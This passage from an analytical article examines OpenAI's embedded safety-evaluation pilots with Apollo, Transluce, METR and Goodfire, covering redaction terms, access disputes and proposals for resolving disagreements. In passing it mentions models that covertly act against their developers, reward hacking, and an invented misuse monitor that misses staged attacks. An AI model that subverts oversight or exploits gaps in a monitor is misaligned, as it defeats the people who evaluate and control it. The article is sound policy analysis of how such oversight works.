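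According to Reuters' sources, the companies worried most that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One source described two measures under discussion: having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures address that worry directly, although an observer's presence may make it harder for an evaluator to interview staff. Control over the published text does little to prevent such leaks, because a person who wants to pass a secret to a rival wouldn't put it in a public report. A report can also reveal a trade secret by accident, but a right to redact the secret is enough to prevent that.

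Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that important intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the rewards a company uses in training may be among its most closely guarded secrets and also the best evidence of whether it accidentally taught a model to cheat. No definition of "confidential" can remove this overlap, so somebody has to decide case by case what the developer may remove.

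The evaluator is in a weak position when that happens, because the developer doesn't have to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said of evaluators' privileged access that, "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

### Apollo's and Transluce's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company also published protocols on dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

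Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly act against their developers, is sending six people for four months. In his newsletter, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its publication terms:

- Apollo will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.
- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
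- Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.
- Apollo can't publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. These terms are far better than those of November 2025, which kept even the contract confidential. The ban on cutting a passage merely because it is unfavourable is particularly useful, though it may be hard to enforce. In the invented monitor report, the company could no longer object to the 20% miss rate as embarrassing, but it could still call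 the figure confidential.

The rule on conversations would cause more trouble. If an engineer tells the evaluators that staff have known about the gap since March, the evaluators can't print that on her word alone. The rule has some merit, since an engineer can be mistaken or may be passing on gossip. But the evaluators then need the company to confirm a fact that makes it look careless, and the company has a strong reason to decline. Apollo could report the refusal, but readers would have to guess why the company refused.

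UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo during the assessment because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. OpenAI names security and commercial grounds separately, but either one keeps the information from both the evaluators and their readers, and a security risk that lasts a month counts the same as a trade secret that lasts for years.

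Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI can read the report in advance and ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, which partly addresses the problem of evidence that evaluators never see.

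One term, much stricter than the rest, bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. If OpenAI kept a model internal because it was too dangerous to release, the public wouldn't read Transluce's findings about it. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the ban, since results about an unreleased model could reveal its plans to competitors. But METR's pilot shows that less drastic solutions are possible. It tested the companies' internal models and published conclusions about internal agents across the industry, while letting each company anonymise its own details.

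| Arrangement | Who approves the text | What the developer may cut | What readers learn about the cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | OpenAI | Anything, because it can refuse approval | Nothing without OpenAI's permission |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, spring 2026 | METR | Non-public information about the company | Only those METR considers highly relevant |
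| METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | Anything, because it can refuse approval | That OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face report, August 2026 | METR and Redwood | Non-public information | A statement that nothing else important is missing |
| Monitoring review, October 2026 | METR and Redwood, for a broad summary only | Sensitive information | That OpenAI could redact, but no independent account of what it cut |
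| Apollo's pilot, November 2026 | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence | How the cuts affect the conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot, November 2026 | Transluce | Non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | Whether the cuts meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its work is therefore closer to consultancy than to an outside check.

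### Criticism of the November agreements

Most critics objected more to the evaluators' limited access than to redaction. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

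The complaint about Slack matters because access to messages affects what evaluators can publish. Apollo may print something an employee said if it can establish the fact independently. In the monitor example, the best proof that staff knew about the gap in March would be a message from March. Without access to such messages, Apollo would more often have to rely on OpenAI to confirm the facts.

OpenAI had fired three safety researchers before the announcement. Mowshowitz reports that all three were closely involved with the Hugging Face report, and that they think the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors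 bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

These three former employees had seen how OpenAI deals with outside investigators, though they may hold a grudge. Mowshowitz adds that the company's stated reason for firing them was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was fair, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, who can't disclose the conversations they missed as a result.

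Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI wouldn't have the final say on so much or set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. The point about different terms is a good one, because a reader who sees that Transluce's report omits internal-only models can't assume that the same rule applied to Apollo. Each report therefore needs to describe the conditions its assessor worked under.

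OpenAI answered that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved, and that they can obtain official statements about what they learn informally. This is a fair defence of a pilot, since both sides are still learning what works, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September if the company wasn't ready to give it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

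The dispute became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, wrote that OpenAI wasn't giving its evaluators the access it had promised and had narrowed the assessment to one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to transcripts, monitors, staff and the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

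Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, but Apollo's terms at least let it say so publicly and explain why. Meinke's complaint is some evidence that the right to discuss conditions works in practice, because an evaluator might have needed permission to make it under the 2025 contract terms.

### Proposed rules for redaction

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover.

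Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how an evaluator can apply this requirement. Transluce calls a flaw a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific technical fix is feasible. It tells the developer about these flaws before it tells the public. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour, such as unreliability or harm to users' wellbeing, in a separate category.

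This definition separates the grounds more clearly than any other in these documents, because it doesn't include damage to the developer's business. Developers and evaluators could use the same test for redactions, but it would need to cover dangerous flaws that nobody can fix, which fail the third condition. Transluce covers some of these cases by also counting the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. But the policy governs what Transluce does with its own findings, leaves the first decision to Transluce, and doesn't provide a way to settle disputes with a developer.

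In their open letter of September 2026, evaluators proposed minimum conditions of their own. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Reuters summarises the conditions as independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. The last of these addresses a problem that METR and Chowdhury describe, which is that an evaluator who offends a developer may not be given access again.

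Independent control of the report works well against a developer that wants to hide a bad result, but less well for protecting real security secrets. Evaluators can misjudge danger too. CAISI's testers at first wrongly thought that nobody could exploit the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent. Even if an evaluator has complete control of the text, somebody who knows the system should be able to block publication of a dangerous detail, at least for a few weeks.

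In September, OpenAI proposed that companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, while companies could protect sensitive information. "Sensitive" could mean a gap in a defence, a trade secret or an embarrassing failure, so this rule would permit nearly everything evaluators complain about. OpenAI later promised Apollo not to cut findings simply because they are unfavourable, which is a clear improvement.

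Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. Redactions are then easier to notice, because readers know which claims the report should address. Apollo's November pilot covers four, including the claim that training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. But a developer can leave an awkward subject off the list. Mowshowitz points out that none of the November assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

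*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Oxford-based research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. A fixed schedule would make it harder to end an assessment quietly, because readers would notice if a company's quarterly report never appeared.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues against a compromise in which the developer publishes the evaluator's verdict but keeps the evidence private. That works for company accounts because accountants have settled rules, so readers know roughly what a clean opinion means. Research on whether humans could lose control of AI has no settled methods, and other researchers need the evidence to develop them. AI companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could check. If Cotra is right, Apollo gave up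 something important when it agreed that OpenAI could ask it to redact the evidence behind a conclusion.

Her argument shows that a redaction can do harm even when the evaluator truthfully states that it didn't affect the conclusions, because the removed evidence may have mattered to somebody asking a different question. Some evidence would help an attacker, though, so her argument doesn't show that all of it should be public.

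### Who should settle a dispute?

Transluce has the most detailed procedure for disagreements about redactions. It first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

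This gives the decision to people who are further from the product teams and can read the disputed passage. It also ensures that the board sees any problem a redaction hides from the public. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and Transluce doesn't say that the committee can order OpenAI to accept publication. An outside referee, chosen by both sides before the work starts, would be more credible. The referee would need security expertise and a confidentiality agreement, and would have to decide within days.

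US freedom of information law is a useful model for separating the grounds for removing material. Government agencies may withhold parts of a document for listed reasons, which include national security and trade secrets but not embarrassment. They must normally mark on the released copy how much they have deleted and under which exemption. If the requester sues, a judge can read the original in private.

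AI companies and evaluators could copy most of this in a contract. Cuts made for security reasons would expire, normally on the day the vulnerability is fixed. The two sides would agree in advance on a short list of topics that could be cut for commercial reasons, such as training methods and release dates. The developer would have to give its reasons by a deadline or lose the right to object, and the referee would settle any remaining disagreements. The developer could still add a reply to the report.

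The companies would have to accept these terms voluntarily, and one that dislikes them can look for a more accommodating evaluator. Evaluators can resist this only if they all insist on the same minimum terms, which is the practical reason for a standard such as AEF-1. Under these terms, the invented report on the misuse monitor would read: "The monitor missed 40 of 200 staged attacks. [One sentence removed: security, until the repair.] Staff have known this since March but postponed the repair until after [five words removed: commercial, until June]."
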